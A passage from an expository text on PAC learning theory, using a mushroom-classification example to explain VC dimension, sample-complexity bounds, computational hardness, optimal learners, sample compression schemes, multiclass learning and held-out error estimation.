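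Dropping the realisability assumption takes ten times as many examples because ε now appears squared. In the realisable setting, one mistake eliminates a rule, and a rule with a true error of ε makes a mistake about once in every 1/ε mushrooms. In the agnostic setting, even the best rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare the rules' error rates, which fluctuate from sample to sample. For a rule with a true error of 30%, the training error on m mushrooms typically differs from the true error by about √(0.3 × 0.7/m). That is 4.6 percentage points for 100 mushrooms and 2.3 for 400, so halving the fluctuation takes four times as many examples. The fluctuation is smaller when the true error is near zero (about one point for a rule with a 1% error and 100 mushrooms), so if the best rule is nearly perfect, the number of examples needed is between the numbers the two formulas give.

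### Classes with infinitely many rules

Suppose the collector also measures the width of each cap and considers *intervals*, rules of the form "poisonous exactly when the cap is between a and b centimetres wide". There are infinitely many intervals, so ln|H| is infinite and neither formula gives a finite bound. But on any actual sample, most intervals give the same labels as many others. Moving b from 8 cm to 8.01 cm changes no labels unless some cap in the sample has a width between those values.

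This suggests counting the labellings that a class can produce on a given set of mushrooms. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way. The *VC dimension*, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Finding one shattered set of size d shows that the dimension is at least d, but showing that it is no higher requires ruling out every set of size d + 1.

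Intervals shatter two caps of widths 4 cm and 8 cm, since some interval contains both, some contains neither, some contains only the 4 cm cap, and some contains only the 8 cm cap. They can't shatter three caps of different widths, because any interval that contains the narrowest and the widest also contains the middle one. So d = 2.

*Rectangles* put limits on two measurements, such as cap width and stalk height. If four mushrooms form a diamond when plotted on these two axes, a rectangle can enclose any selection of them and leave out the others. With any five mushrooms, a rectangle that contains the widest, the narrowest, the tallest and the shortest also contains the rest, so d = 4.

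*Half-spaces* divide the inputs with a straight line, or with a flat surface when there are more than two measurements. In the plane, a line can separate three points in every possible way if they don't lie on one line. No four points can be separated in every way. If one point is inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. So d = 3 in the plane, and with n measurements d = n + 1.

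A finite class has a VC dimension d of at most log₂|H|, because shattering d inputs takes at least 2ᵈ rules. The conjunctions of ten features have d = 10, and the class of all functions on the 1,024 descriptions has d = 1,024. The VC dimension doesn't always equal the number of adjustable numbers in a rule, though it does for intervals (two) and rectangles (four). The rule "poisonous when sin(θ × width) is positive" has only one adjustable number, θ, but its class has infinite VC dimension. A large θ makes the sine wave oscillate rapidly, so any number of widths can be chosen such that every pattern of labels on them is produced by some θ.

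### From shattering to counting

The Sauer–Shelah lemma turns the VC dimension into a limit on the number of labellings. On m inputs, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

different labellings, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs from m. For m ≥ d, this is at most (em/d)ᵈ. Intervals can therefore label 100 caps of different widths in at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 ways, and in fact they reach this number exactly. There are about 10³⁰ labellings in all.

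To prove this, we first show that any collection of L different labellings shatters at least L subsets of the mushrooms, counting the empty subset, which any single labelling shatters. We pick a mushroom and split the collection into the L₁ labellings that call it poisonous and the L₂ that call it edible. Suppose the claim holds on the remaining mushrooms, so the two groups shatter at least L₁ and L₂ subsets of them. If both groups shatter the same subset, we have counted it twice, but the whole collection also shatters that subset with the picked mushroom added, which makes up for the double count. The whole collection therefore shatters at least L₁ + L₂ = L subsets, and the claim follows by adding one mushroom at a time. If the class shatters no subset with more than d members, L can't exceed the number of subsets with at most d members, which is the sum above.

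If d is infinite, then for every m there are m inputs that the class can label in all 2ᵐ ways. If d is finite, the number of labellings of m inputs grows no faster than mᵈ, so no class has a growth rate between polynomial and exponential.

### The ghost sample

We can't directly replace |H| in the union bound with the number of labellings, because two intervals that agree on every mushroom in the sample can have very different true errors. The true error depends on all the mushrooms still in the wood. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by imagining a second sample of m mushrooms, now known as a *ghost sample*, which nobody has to collect. In the realisable setting, the argument goes like this.

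1. Suppose some rule with a true error above ε fits the whole real sample. On the ghost sample we expect it to make more than εm mistakes. If m is at least 8/ε, it makes at least εm/2 mistakes there with a probability of at least one half.
2. So the probability that a bad rule fits the real sample is at most twice the probability that some rule fits the real sample but makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the ghost sample. This second event depends only on how rules label 2m mushrooms.
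3. Pool the 2m mushrooms and deal them at random into a real half and a ghost half. Since all the draws were independent and from one distribution, this changes no probabilities. For a labelling with k mistakes in the pool, the chance that every mistake lands in the ghost half is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so at most 2^(−εm/2).
4. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, there are at most (2em/d)ᵈ labellings of the pool. The union bound now applies to these, and the probability that a bad rule survives is at most 2(2em/d)ᵈ × 2^(−εm/2).

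The last factor shrinks exponentially with m, while the number of labellings grows only as a power of m, so the product eventually falls below any δ. For intervals of cap width, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the product falls below δ at 1,244 examples.

A direct argument gives a much smaller number. Suppose the learner returns the narrowest interval that contains every poisonous cap in the sample. It can be wrong only about caps in two strips, one at each end of the true interval. If its error is above ε, then the sample missed a strip of probability ε/2 at one end or the other. The probability of this is at most 2(1 − ε/2)ᵐ, which is no more than δ when m ≥ (2/ε) ln(2/δ), or 212 examples. Similarly, the ghost-sample formula gives about 4,850 examples for the conjunctions, where counting them gave 312. General bounds of this kind show what the number of examples depends on, but they are often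 poor estimates of the number itself.

### Learnable exactly when the VC dimension is finite

For classifiers with two possible labels, the results fit together into one theorem, sometimes called the fundamental theorem of PAC learning. Apart from some technical conditions on infinite classes, the following are equivalent:

- the class has a finite VC dimension;
- uniform convergence holds, with a sample size that works for every distribution;
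- some learner can get within ε of the best hypothesis in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution (agnostic learning);
- some learner can reach a true error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever a perfect hypothesis exists (realisable learning).

The ghost sample argument shows that a finite VC dimension implies the guarantees. For the converse, suppose d is infinite. Then for any m, the class shatters some set of 2m inputs, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to that set. Because the set is shattered, the class contains the labelling function on which the learner fails, so the learner can fail even under realisability.

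In the agnostic setting, the number of examples needed is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² up to a constant factor, and the same is true for uniform convergence. The ghost-sample argument gave an upper bound with d ln(1/ε) in place of d, and later work by Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand removed the logarithm (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026, *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*). In the realisable setting, the best learners need about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, but a learner that returns any consistent hypothesis may need d ln(1/ε) in place of d.

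The lower bounds come from woods that are hard to learn from. In the realisable case, the wood contains d descriptions that the class shatters, one very common and the rest rare, as in the wood with 73% of one kind. A learner then has to wait for the rare ones to turn up. In the agnostic case, the expert's label for each of the d descriptions is almost a coin toss, leaning one way or the other by about ε. Finding out which way the label leans takes roughly 1/ε² specimens of each description, so about d/ε² in total.

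Many classifiers return a score, such as "70% likely to be poisonous", so their functions take real values. For these, the *fat-shattering dimension* replaces d. At a scale γ, it is the size of the largest set of inputs that can each be given a threshold so that, for every pattern of highs and lows, some function in the class is at least γ/2 above the threshold at each high input and at least γ/2 below it at each low one. If this dimension is d at scale γ, one can hope to estimate all the averages to within γ + ε. Earlier results either needed extra logarithmic factors in the number of examples or guaranteed only a constant multiple of γ, plus ε. In October 2026, Alon and colleagues proved that about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for γ + ε, the same number as for two labels, and that no general bound based on the dimension at that one scale can do better.

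### What the guarantee assumes and leaves out

The guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. von Luxburg and Schölkopf contrast this with ordinary statistics, which usually assumes that the data come from a known family of distributions and estimates its parameters. The collector can therefore use the 312-example guarantee without knowing anything about her wood. But because 312 examples have to be enough for any wood, even the worst case, she may need far fewer for hers.

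The guarantee still requires independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the 312 specimens come from 30 clumps, each of a single kind, she may have little more than 30 independent examples. For 30 examples, the formula for conjunctions gives a maximum error of 52%, which is too high to be useful. She must also keep specimens with identical descriptions, because each one counts as a separate draw from the wood.

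She must also fix the class before looking at the labels. For a class with a single rule, the formula gives only 93 examples. That number is valid if a friend wrote the rule down last year, but not if she looked at the sample, composed a rule to fit it, and declared that her class contained only that rule. |H| should count every rule she would have been willing to consider, which can be hard to determine after weeks of trying things out.

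The agnostic version allows wrong labels, as long as future labels come from the same process. In the realisable version, a single wrong label can eliminate the right rule.

The 1% limits how often the procedure fails across repeated samples. If many collectors each drew their own 312 mushrooms from the wood, at most about one in a hundred would end up with a conjunction whose true error exceeds 5%. An unlucky collector couldn't tell from her sample that she was the one. δ also doesn't include the chance that an assumption is false, which in practice may well be the larger risk.

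The guarantee also doesn't cover where the remaining errors fall or whether the expert's labels are the ones the collector wanted. It can be uninformative for very large classes of rules, and these formulas usually give vacuous bounds for large neural networks. It applies only if the learner can find a rule that fits the examples.

### Enough examples, too much computation

A conjunction that fits the examples is easy to find. The learner starts with all ten features of one poisonous mushroom as requirements, then deletes every requirement that another poisonous mushroom fails. In the earlier four-mushroom table, the two poisonous specimens agree on four features, so the remaining rule is "foul smell, no green spores, bruises, and no scales on the cap". Neither edible specimen smells foul, so the rule fits all four. The work grows only in proportion to the number of examples times the number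 of features.

Half-spaces are manageable too. Such a rule gives each feature a weight and calls a mushroom poisonous when the total passes a threshold. Each example gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and Goldberg and colleagues note that linear programming finds weights satisfying all of them in polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The same method can learn more complicated rules if we add products of features as new features. With ten features, adding the 45 products of two gives 55 features in all. This extends to decision trees and other rich classes, but the number of products and the computing time rise steeply with the number of features in each product.

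Some classes are hard to learn because the answer must take a particular form. There are at most 3³⁰ rules made of three conjunctions joined by "or", so 752 examples are enough for the collector. But finding such a rule that fits the examples is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The learner can avoid this by searching a larger class in which fitting is easier, but it then needs more examples.

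Cryptography supplies cases where no change of form helps. A *pseudorandom function* quickly computes a label from a secret key and an input, but anyone without the key and with a realistic amount of computing time cannot tell its labels from coin tosses. Suppose the oracle labels inputs with such a function and a 128-bit key. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, so by the finite-class formula, 1,867 examples are enough for a 5% error. The learner could try every key and return one that fits, but at a trillion keys per second this would take about 10¹⁹ years.

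Goldberg and colleagues give the standard argument that no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function's labels noticeably better than chance. Suppose one could. Then we could use it to test whether an unknown source of labels is pseudorandom or truly random. We would train the learner on some labelled examples, have it predict the label of a fresh input, and compare the prediction with the source's label. The two would match half the time if the labels were truly random, and noticeably more often if they were pseudorandom. But by definition, no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a truly random one. The argument places no restriction on the form of the learner's classifier, and a version of it holds even when the learner can choose which inputs to have labelled.

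If secure pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient learner works for every function that a small circuit can compute, even though a modest number of examples would be enough. This is consistent with the success of machine learning in practice because, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, practical methods aren't guaranteed to work for all small circuits. The properties they are used to predict, such as whether a mushroom is edible, presumably aren't pseudorandom.

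### Which hardness assumptions still stand

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. They exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Results about the hardness of learning therefore rest on assumptions, and several related assumptions were refuted or weakened in late 2026.

The exponential-time hypothesis is false. It stated that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes/no variables, can all be satisfied at once. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the proof that OpenAI announced in October, which Anthropic soon followed with its own. The new algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) steps. A month later,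 *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

Any claim that relies on this hypothesis to show that a learning problem needs exponential time is now unsupported. Such a claim could still be true for another reason, as Computational Complexity stresses. The new running time is still far above polynomial, so the three-conjunction problem remains NP-hard and the result gives no fast algorithm for it.

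The refutation does not break the cryptographic argument either. One can write the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT problem, but the usual translation adds a variable for every step of the circuit, so a 128-bit key can turn into a problem with many thousands of variables. Even with a modest saving in the exponent, the new algorithm may then be slower than trying every key. The blog makes the same point about other problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, where the translation creates too many variables for the new algorithm to bring any improvement.

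Some hardness results for narrower classes assume that particular problems are hard, so each result needs checking separately. Many use lattice problems, such as learning with errors, which is itself a learning problem: the task is to recover a hidden linear function in modular arithmetic from noisy values. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the position on 30 November. Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems with extra algebraic structure in about n^(O(log n)) steps, much faster than anyone had expected for large n. It found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either type. The assessment also mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that do use the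 refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, but these are only slightly faster than exponential. A hardness result based on unstructured lattices is therefore more reliable than one based on structured lattices, particularly if the learner might have a quantum computer.

Other hardness results, including some for Boolean formulas, assume that factoring large numbers is hard. Rumours of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm circulated in November, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of 25 November. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said jointly that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Relying on a result that assumes factoring is hard would be unwise until more is known.

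The result for general circuits depends much less on the security of any particular cryptosystem. An efficient learner for all small circuits would break every pseudorandom function, and therefore every one-way function, so the result holds as long as some one-way function remains secure.

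## Choosing a learning rule when many classifiers fit the data

Some consistent hypotheses are better than others. In the realisable setting, the optimal number of examples is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, but a learner that returns an arbitrary consistent hypothesis can need (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

### Ten poisonous descriptions

Suppose the collector knows that exactly ten of the 1,024 descriptions are poisonous, but not which ten. Her class contains every rule that calls exactly ten descriptions poisonous, and its VC dimension is 10. Suppose also that none of the ten occurs in her wood, where the other 1,014 are equally common.

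Every mushroom in her sample is then edible, so a consistent rule from the class must choose the ten descriptions it labels poisonous from those she hasn't seen. After about 4,700 mushrooms, around ten harmless descriptions are still missing, and nothing distinguishes them from the ten poisonous ones. The learner picks ten out of about twenty and gets about five wrong, for a true error of about 0.5%.

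A learner that may go outside the class can do better by calling a description poisonous only if the expert has labelled it so. In this wood it makes no mistakes at all. In any other wood it can miss only poisonous descriptions that haven't turned up yet. A description with probability p adds p(1 − p)ᵐ to the average error, which is never more than about 1/(em), so the average error is at most about 10/(em). That is below 0.5% after about 750 mushrooms. (All of this learner's mistakes, however, are poisonous mushrooms that it calls edible.)

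A learner is *proper* if it always returns a member of its hypothesis class. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) cites a 2020 result by Bousquet and colleagues that, for every d and all ε and δ below 1/100, there is a class on which every proper learner needs the extra logarithmic factor. No way of choosing a single rule from such a class avoids it. The factor is modest, since ln(1/ε) is about 3 at 5% error and about 7 at 0.1%.

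### Letting several classifiers vote

A learner can leave the class by training several classifiers and taking a majority vote. Hans Simon showed in 2015 that voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data replaces the logarithm with a factor that grows extremely slowly. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed that factor too, matching the lower bound up to a constant.

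Hanneke's procedure trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the sample and combines them by a vote. It divides the sample into a working part and three side parts, A, B and C, and then calls itself three times on the working part. The classifiers from the first call also train on B and C, those from the second on A and C, and those from the third on A and B. Each call splits its working part again in the same way, until that part is very small.

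The first group's classifiers were trained without A, so A is a fair test of their majority vote. If that majority is wrong about a sizeable set of mushrooms, A probably contains several of them. The classifiers in the other two groups had to fit A, so they rarely misclassify the mushrooms that the first group's majority gets wrong. When the final vote misclassifies a mushroom, a randomly chosen group's majority and a random classifier from the other groups have at least a 1 in 12 chance of both being wrong about it. The error of the final vote is therefore at most 12 times the average probability that both are wrong.

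For m examples, this takes about m^0.79 classifiers (roughly 1,500 for 10,000 examples), each trained on two thirds of the data. *Bagging*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 as a practical heuristic, is much simpler. It trains a classifier on each of several random samples, drawn with replacement from the training data, and takes a vote. In *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022), Larsen proved that bagging is optimal too. According to Høgsgaard, 18 ln(2m/δ) classifiers are enough, which is about 260 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01.

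Each of those classifiers may still have to be trained on a sizeable share of the data, which is slow if training time rises steeply with the number of examples. Høgsgaard's own learner is also optimal up to a constant, and it never trains on more than 550d examples at a time. This limit helps only when the sample is much larger than 550d.

### Why three classifiers are enough

The simplest vote splits the sample into thirds, trains one consistent classifier on each third, and predicts the majority label. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved in 2024 that its average error is optimal up to a constant, and conjectured that the same is true of its error bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in June 2026 in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

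Such a vote can help in the wood with no poisonous mushrooms. Suppose the collector has 3,000 mushrooms, and her proper learner labels ten descriptions poisonous, picked at random from those it hasn't seen. Its error is about 0.8% when trained on all 3,000 mushrooms and about 1% when trained on only 1,000. But a vote of three classifiers, each trained on 1,000, is wrong about a description only if at least two of the three random lists include it, so its error is about 0.03%. If the learner instead took the first ten unseen descriptions from a fixed list, the three classifiers' lists would overlap much more and most of this gain would disappear.

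The general proof also starts from the fact that the vote is wrong only when at least two of the three classifiers are wrong about the same mushroom. The vote's error rate is therefore at most the sum, over the three pairs of classifiers, of the probability that both are wrong about a new mushroom.

Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier trained on a random third of the data is wrong about x. Two classifiers trained on separate thirds are both wrong about x with probability p(x)². Averaged over the distribution of examples, p(x) gives the expected error of one classifier, and p(x)² gives the probability that both are wrong. Squaring p(x) removes the logarithm from the error bound, as shown below.

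1. Take the mushrooms for which p(x) is above some value a, and let β(a) be their share of the wood. If a third of the data has m mushrooms, it contains about β(a)m of these.
2. The ordinary bound for consistent classifiers also applies within this group. It limits the classifier's error there to roughly d ln(e/a)/(β(a)m). But the error within the group averages more than a, by the way we chose the group. So β(a) is at most a constant times d ln(e/a)/(am).
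3. The average of p(x)² equals the integral of 2a·β(a) for a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound, and the integral of ln(e/a) is just 2, so the average is at most a constant times d/m.

For a single classifier, the integral has no factor of a to cancel the 1/a, so small values of a contribute a logarithm. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy extend the argument to about ln(1/δ) fresh mushrooms at once.

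### An optimal rate and a usable number

Their theorem guarantees that the true error after n examples is at most 10⁷ × (d + ln(1/δ))/n. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the collector needs about 146 million mushrooms to bring this bound below 100% and about 2.9 billion to bring it down to 5%.

The older bound for an arbitrary consistent classifier, which has an extra logarithm, falls below 100% at 141 examples and reaches 5% at about 4,850. The new bound eventually becomes smaller than the older one, because the logarithm grows without limit, but for these values of d and δ that happens only when the number of examples has more than two million digits. Nobody has shown that the vote needs anything like that many examples to perform well. The new bound's constant comes from the steps of the proof, which was designed to get the right dependence on d, δ and n.

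Another optimal learner has a much better constant. It builds on the *one-inclusion graph*, a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. To classify a new mushroom, the method lists every way the class can label the m training mushrooms and the new one together. For each pair of labellings that differ on only one mushroom, it marks one as preferred, without regard to which mushroom is new. Either one labelling or one pair fits the m known labels. If a pair fits, the learner gives the new mushroom its label from the preferred labelling.

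Haussler and colleagues showed that the preferences can be arranged so that each labelling loses in at most d of its pairs. Each of the m + 1 mushrooms is equally likely to be the new one, so the average error is at most d/(m + 1). With d = 10, this bound is 5% after 199 mushrooms. The bound applies only to the average error. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method isn't always optimal when δ is small, but that a vote of such predictors, trained on increasingly long initial stretches of the sample, is optimal.

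*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) gives a version of the bound in which 9.64 × (d + ln(2/δ))/ε examples are enough. For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 2,950 examples, compared with 4,850 under the older bound, but the learner may have to work through a very long list of labellings. For conjunctions, which also have d = 10, counting the classifiers in the class gave a bound of 312 examples for any consistent rule. At realistic sample sizes, the collector can't use the optimal rates to choose between these learners.

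### Rules that a few examples determine

We can also have reason to trust a fitted classifier because only a few of the examples determine it. The rectangles from earlier classify a mushroom as poisonous when its cap width and stalk height both lie within certain limits. From her sample, the collector can keep at most four poisonous mushrooms, those with the narrowest cap, the widest cap, the shortest stalk and the tallest stalk. From these alone, a colleague can draw the smallest rectangle that contains them. It contains every poisonous mushroom in the sample, and it contains no edible ones because it lies inside the true rectangle. The colleague can therefore use it to recover every label in the sample, however large the sample is.

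A *sample compression scheme* for a class of classifiers consists of a method for choosing at most k examples from a sample, possibly with a short string of extra bits, and a method for reconstructing from these a rule that fits the entire sample.

A rule that can be reconstructed in this way probably has a low true error. Goldberg and colleagues give the argument, which is due to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Suppose the sample has 536 mushrooms, and we fix four positions in it before seeing the sample. The mushrooms in those positions determine a rectangle, and the other 532 are a fair test of it because they were not used to draw it. If the rectangle's true error is above 5%, the probability that it classifies all 532 correctly is below e^(−0.05 × 532), or about three in a trillion. The collector actually chose the four positions after seeing the data, but there are only about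 3.4 billion ways to choose four positions from 536. By the union bound, the probability that any rectangle drawn from four or fewer mushrooms has a true error above 5% and still classifies all the others correctly is below 1%.

So 536 examples are enough for a 5% error with δ = 0.01, while the general VC bound for rectangles requires about 2,150. The argument resembles the one for short descriptions in the previous section, except that here the description can include examples. It therefore works for infinite classes such as rectangles, since four mushrooms determine the rectangle the learner returns, even though no finite number of bits could single out every possible rectangle. Each extra bit in the description doubles the number of cases in the union bound.

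### How few examples are enough

Littlestone and Warmuth introduced compression schemes in 1986 and asked whether every class of finite VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that O(d) examples are always enough. Early schemes for general classes used boosting, which trains classifiers one after another with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. These schemes kept O(d log m) of the m training examples, so their size still grew with the sample. Thirty years after the question was posed, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff found the first scheme whose size doesn't depend on m, but its size is exponential in d, 2^(O(d)).

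*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reduced this to O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits. A team of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof without hints, for about $344. The agents started with a bound of roughly d¹⁶ and improved it in several steps, and the human authors then simplified the proof.

In this scheme, the reconstructed rule is a weighted vote of hypotheses from the class. The collector has to tell her colleague which hypotheses the vote includes and their weights, using almost only mushrooms from the sample.

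The collector and her colleague agree in advance on an order for all the hypotheses in the class. The collector then sends a set W of mushrooms, whose labels her colleague can ignore. For each way the class can label W, the colleague takes the first hypothesis in the order that labels W that way. These hypotheses are the voters. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, there are at most (|W| + 1)ᵈ of them, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

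Suppose some weighting of these voters puts at most a quarter of the weight on the wrong label for each mushroom in the sample. The collector starts with equal weights. In each round, she finds the mushroom with the most weight on the wrong label, adds it and its label to the summary, and lowers the weight of every voter that got it wrong. After O(d log d) rounds, the average of the weights she has used gives the right label a majority on every mushroom in the sample. Her colleague can repeat the calculation from the labelled mushrooms and the extra bits, which give their order, so the collector doesn't need to send the weights.

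Choosing W is the hard part. Hypotheses that agree on W form a *cell*, and the first hypothesis in each cell is its voter. At the start W is empty, so there is one cell, and all the weight is on a hypothesis that fits the sample. In each round the collector moves weight towards earlier hypotheses in the same cell, as far as a small allowance for errors permits. Earlier and later hypotheses tend to disagree about the mushrooms on which this allowance runs out, so adding some of these mushrooms to W splits the cells.

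If at least half of the weight is in cells where a single hypothesis holds more than half of the cell's weight, one last batch of mushrooms separates these dominant hypotheses from everything before them. They become voters, and the search ends. Otherwise, a smaller batch splits the cells enough to raise their entropy by at least 1/128 of a bit. Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread over the cells, and it can never exceed d log₂(|W| + 1), so there are only O(d log d) such rounds. Each adds O(d log d) mushrooms, which gives the d² log² d in the theorem.

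The constants in the proof are again so large that, for d = 10, W could contain more than 850 billion mushrooms. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a fast way to find the summary.

Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture remains open. Some classes need at least d examples, and no class with two labels is known to need more than d labelled ones. Cai and colleagues point out that most of the excess in their scheme comes from the unlabelled mushrooms in W.

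These compression schemes may also reconstruct a rule outside the class. For example, a vote of conjunctions need not be a conjunction. Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, proved that every class of VC dimension d also has a proper scheme, one that always reconstructs a member of the class. Its total size is 2^(O(d)), and it is an open problem whether a proper scheme can have polynomial size, or even size O(d). A proper scheme of size O(d) would be compatible with the lower bound for proper learners, since the general guarantee for compression schemes also includes a logarithm.

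### More than two labels

When there are many possible labels, choosing the wrong consistent classifier can increase the number of examples needed by far more than a logarithmic factor. Suppose the expert says "edible" for an edible mushroom, but gives the complete list of poisonous descriptions for a poisonous one. Each possible list counts as a different label. A careful learner labels everything edible until it receives a list, then uses the list to label every mushroom correctly. Its error can exceed 5% only if more than 5% of the mushrooms are poisonous and none of them appeared in the examples, so 90 examples are enough for δ = 0.01.

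A careless learner could instead return the rule that classifies every description missing from the sample as poisonous. This rule also belongs to the class and fits the examples. If nothing in the wood is poisonous and all 1,024 descriptions are equally common, the careless learner needs about 3,070 mushrooms to reach a 5% error. With 40 features, it would need about 3.3 trillion, while the careful learner would still need only 90.

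With infinitely many labels, the *DS dimension*, named after Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, replaces the VC dimension. It is the largest number n of inputs for which the class produces a finite, non-empty collection of labellings where, for any labelling and any one of the n inputs, another labelling in the collection differs from it only on that input. So knowing n − 1 of the labels never determines the last one. With two labels, such a collection has to contain all 2ⁿ labellings, so the definition reduces to shattering.

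Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite, but their upper bound on the number of examples grew as the dimension to the power 1.5. Pabbaraju reduced this to linear growth by extending the argument behind the one-inclusion graph. With many labels, a group of labellings that differ only on one mushroom may have more than two members, and the learner prefers one labelling in each group. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had conjectured in 2014 that the density, which determines how often the learner must prefer another labelling to the true one, is at most a constant times the DS dimension. Pabbaraju proved this using a structural result that Hanneke and others had found earlier in 2026. The optimal number of examples in the realisable setting is therefore (d + ln(1/δ))/ε up to a constant factor, where d is the DS dimension.

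With finitely many labels, every learnable class has a compression scheme whose size doesn't depend on the sample. With infinitely many labels, a class can be learnable even though no fixed number of examples can summarise every sample. Pabbaraju's earlier work showed that this can happen even for a class of DS dimension 1. The 2026 paper shows that about d log m examples are always enough and that some classes need that many.

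### Several correct answers

An input can have more than one correct label. For example, a theorem can have many proofs, and many programs can meet the same specification. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learners that need to give only one of the correct labels. They compare three kinds of training data: the full set of correct labels for each input, a yes or no on whether the learner's proposed label is correct, and a *demonstration*, which is one correct label chosen by someone else.

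Demonstrations can be much less informative than a full list of correct answers or a yes or no to the learner's answer. In one example, adapted here to mushrooms, the learner must choose between drying, pickling and freezing as a way to preserve them. Under all but one of the hypotheses, drying works for every mushroom, and so does either pickling or freezing, depending on the mushroom's description. Under the remaining hypothesis, pickling and freezing always work and drying never does. If the expert lists every method that works for a single mushroom, or just says whether drying works for it, the learner can pick one method that works for every mushroom.

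But suppose the expert demonstrates one method per mushroom and never happens to choose drying. The learner sees some mushrooms pickled and others frozen, which is consistent with both possibilities. If it answers "drying", it may be wrong every time. If it answers "pickling" for a description it hasn't seen, it may also be wrong, because freezing may be the only method besides drying that works. It can't guarantee a low error until it has seen most of the descriptions that occur.

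The same reasoning applies in general. If a demonstrator shows only labels that are correct under several hypotheses, the learner must find answers that are correct under all of them. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, if there are finitely many labels and at most ℓ are correct for any input, a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its hypotheses are learnable from full sets.

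Even then, learning from demonstrations can require many more examples than learning from full sets of correct answers. If each input has up to ℓ correct answers and the permitted error is ε, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, while the number of full sets grows only as 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. With up to three correct answers per input, halving the permitted error can therefore require eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many full sets. Supervised fine-tuning of language models typically uses demonstrations, with one correct output for each prompt.

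## Measuring the error on held-back examples and checking the labels

A collector with labelled mushrooms to spare can measure a classifier's error without knowing anything about the learner that produced it. Before training, she sets aside some of the mushrooms at random as the *held-out set*. The learner trains on the rest, and she then counts the finished classifier's mistakes on the held-out set.

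Earlier, 93 mushrooms were enough to show that a rule's true error was below 5%, with a 1% risk, but only if somebody had written the rule down before seeing them. The same reasoning applies to any classifier tested on a held-out set, because the classifier is fixed before the test. The union bound then has a single term, however many functions the learner could have chosen from. For a learner free to return any function, fitting 100 training mushrooms gave an upper bound of 714% on the error. If the classifier it returns then labels 100 held-out mushrooms correctly, the bound is 4.5%, with the same 1% risk.

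### No mistakes in a thousand

Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 held-out mushrooms. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p is above about 0.3%. The 95% upper limit on its error rate is therefore about 0.3%, so it could still make about 3,000 mistakes in a million uses. In general, n examples without a mistake give a limit of about 3/n, so the collector would need about three million mushrooms, all classified correctly, to show that the error rate is below one in a million.

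The limit is much weaker for any particular kind of mushroom. If 1% of the mushrooms in the wood have green spores, the 1,000 will include about ten of them, and classifying all ten correctly only shows that the error on green-spored mushrooms is below 26%.

With 10,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts a classifier's true error within 1.4 percentage points of the measured error, at 95% confidence. (An exact calculation gives a margin of at most about 1 point.) If the collector tests 1,000 classifiers on the same mushrooms and wants all 1,000 margins to hold at once with the same confidence, the union bound widens each margin to 2.3 points. The widening depends on how many classifiers she tested, which she knows, and not on how many the learner might have returned.

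As before, all of this applies only to independent draws from the wood where she will use the classifier.

### Using the same held-out set again

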